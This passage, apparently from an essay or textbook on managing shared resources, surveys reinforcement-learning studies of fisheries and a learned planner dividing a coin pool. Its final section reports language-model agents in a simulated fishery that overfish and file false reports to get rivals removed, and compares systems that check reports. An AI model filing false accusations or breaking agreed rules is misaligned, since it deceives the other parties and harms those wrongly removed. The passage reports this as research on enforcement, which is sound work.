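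The signal was a number unrelated to the fish, but the agents learned to use it to schedule their fishing. In a group of four, two fished on the first and third numbers and the other two on the second and fourth. A pair given three numbers took turns on the first two and mostly rested on the third, possibly to let the stock recover. Without the signal, groups that sustained the stock did so by having every agent fish with moderate effort at every step, which is harder to coordinate in a large group.

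The signal raised total earnings by 258% on average and widened the range of conditions in which the stock survived by 46%. The discount factor was the same throughout, so the improvement came from better coordination. But another learning algorithm, DDPG, never found a sustainable policy with or without the signal.

Nobody sets the limit in this fishery, and nothing stops an agent from fishing out of turn, so a timetable that emerges from training could fail if a newcomer ignored it. The agents in the commons game, by contrast, defended their territories by driving rivals away.

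A cap on the size of the fleet needs less cooperation. At the growth rate in these experiments, the stock survives however impatient the agents are, provided their combined catch at full effort is less than about 63% of the stock per step. Whoever licenses the boats sets the cap, and the boats cannot exceed it. But constant fishing at full effort keeps the stock small and the catches poor, so the fleet still gains from taking turns.

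### A planner that controls the pool

In *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2024) put a learning agent in charge of a resource that people shared. In each round, the agent divided a pool of up to 200 coins among four players, who could keep their coins as earnings or return some to the pool. Returned coins grew by 40%.

If the planner divides the pool equally, a returned coin becomes 1.4 coins, but the player who returned it gets only 0.35. Keeping the coin is therefore better at any discount factor γ, unless returning it influences the other players. If the planner divides the pool in proportion to what each player returned, that player gets all 1.4 coins, so returning the coin is worthwhile for any γ above about 0.71. The proportional rule in effect gives each player a private stock, which a player permanently loses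 by returning nothing in any round.

Equal division usually led to collapse, and only 5% of games ended with all four players still active. Under proportional division, 60% of games lasted the full 40 rounds, but none of them ended with all four players still active.

The researchers trained the planner with neural networks that imitated human players. When new people played, the planner produced about 150% more earnings than proportional division. It usually withheld coins from players who returned nothing for one to five rounds, then made them a generous offer. It divided the pool more equally when the pool was fuller.

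The researchers turned this into a simpler rule, which divides a fraction (pool/200)²² of the coins equally and the rest in proportion to past returns. The equal portion is about 10% when the pool holds 180 coins and about 57% when it holds 195. In a direct comparison, players earned about as much under the simple rule as under the learned planner, and earnings were less unequal. Players later earned more under a retrained planner, but they still preferred the simple rule and judged it fairer and easier to understand.

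In *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*, Oin, Zou and Wang (2026) found a similar pattern among simulated agents in a network of overlapping pools. Equal division reduced cooperation almost to zero, and proportional division sustained it at about 50% with high inequality. A learned planner raised cooperation to nearly 100%.

In both studies, the planner sets the limit and hands out the resource, so nobody can take more than the planner allows. This might suit a reservoir with a locked gate, but not an ocean fishery, where the main difficulty is keeping people from exceeding the limit.

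### When agents report one another

If nobody controls access, the users may have to police one another. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) tested this with language models in a version of the GovSim fishery. Groups of 4 to 20 agents shared a lake that held 3,000 fish and could replace at most 225 per round. Each agent could catch up to 100, so even four could overfish it. The rules, adapted from a United Nations code of conduct, called for sustainable fishing and honest catch reports but set no numerical quota.

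Half the agents in each group were likely to break the rules. Agents could report one another, and reports could lead to removal. A removed agent earned nothing afterwards. Under the simplest system, any report led to removal. Some models had earlier been trained on bad advice and insecure code, which had made them misbehave. In the fishery, these models mostly reported real violations, perhaps because other agents' overfishing reduced their own catches. Models told to win by any means filed so many false reports that most agents had been removed within three rounds.

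The researchers then tried checking the reports with a small language model. They also tried giving each agent a reputation, so that reports from unreliable agents carried less weight. The table shows how well each system removed violators and spared other agents in the fishery. A score of 1 means the system did no better than removing agents at random.

| How the system treats reports | Misaligned by earlier training | Told to win at any cost | Told to misuse reports |
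|---|---|---|---|
| Removes anyone reported | 3.14 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Checks each report | 3.76 | 1.24 | 0.92 |
| Checks, and removes false reporters | 4.23 | 1.62 | 2.45 |
| Weights reports by reputation | 7.65 | 1.25 | 1.56 |
| Also penalizes repeated false reports more heavily | 4.47 | 1.91 | 2.23 |

No system was best in every case. Removing false reporters worked well against deliberate abuse, but in the other settings it also punished honest agents for mistakes. The last system did well most consistently. The scores measure who was removed and do not show how many fish survived.

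Whether the threat of removal deters an agent depends on its patience. Suppose eight agents share the lake's maximum growth, so that each can take about 28 fish per round. One considers taking 100 every round until the others get it removed. If we ignore the damage to the stock, restraint is the better choice when

γ > 72/(72 + 28p),

where p is the chance of removal after each violation. The threshold for γ is 0.72 if removal is certain, about 0.93 if p is 20%, and 0.98 if p is 5%. An impatient agent may therefore break the rules even though it expects to be caught eventually. Removing it still prevents it from taking more fish, but by then the others may have a much smaller stock to share.
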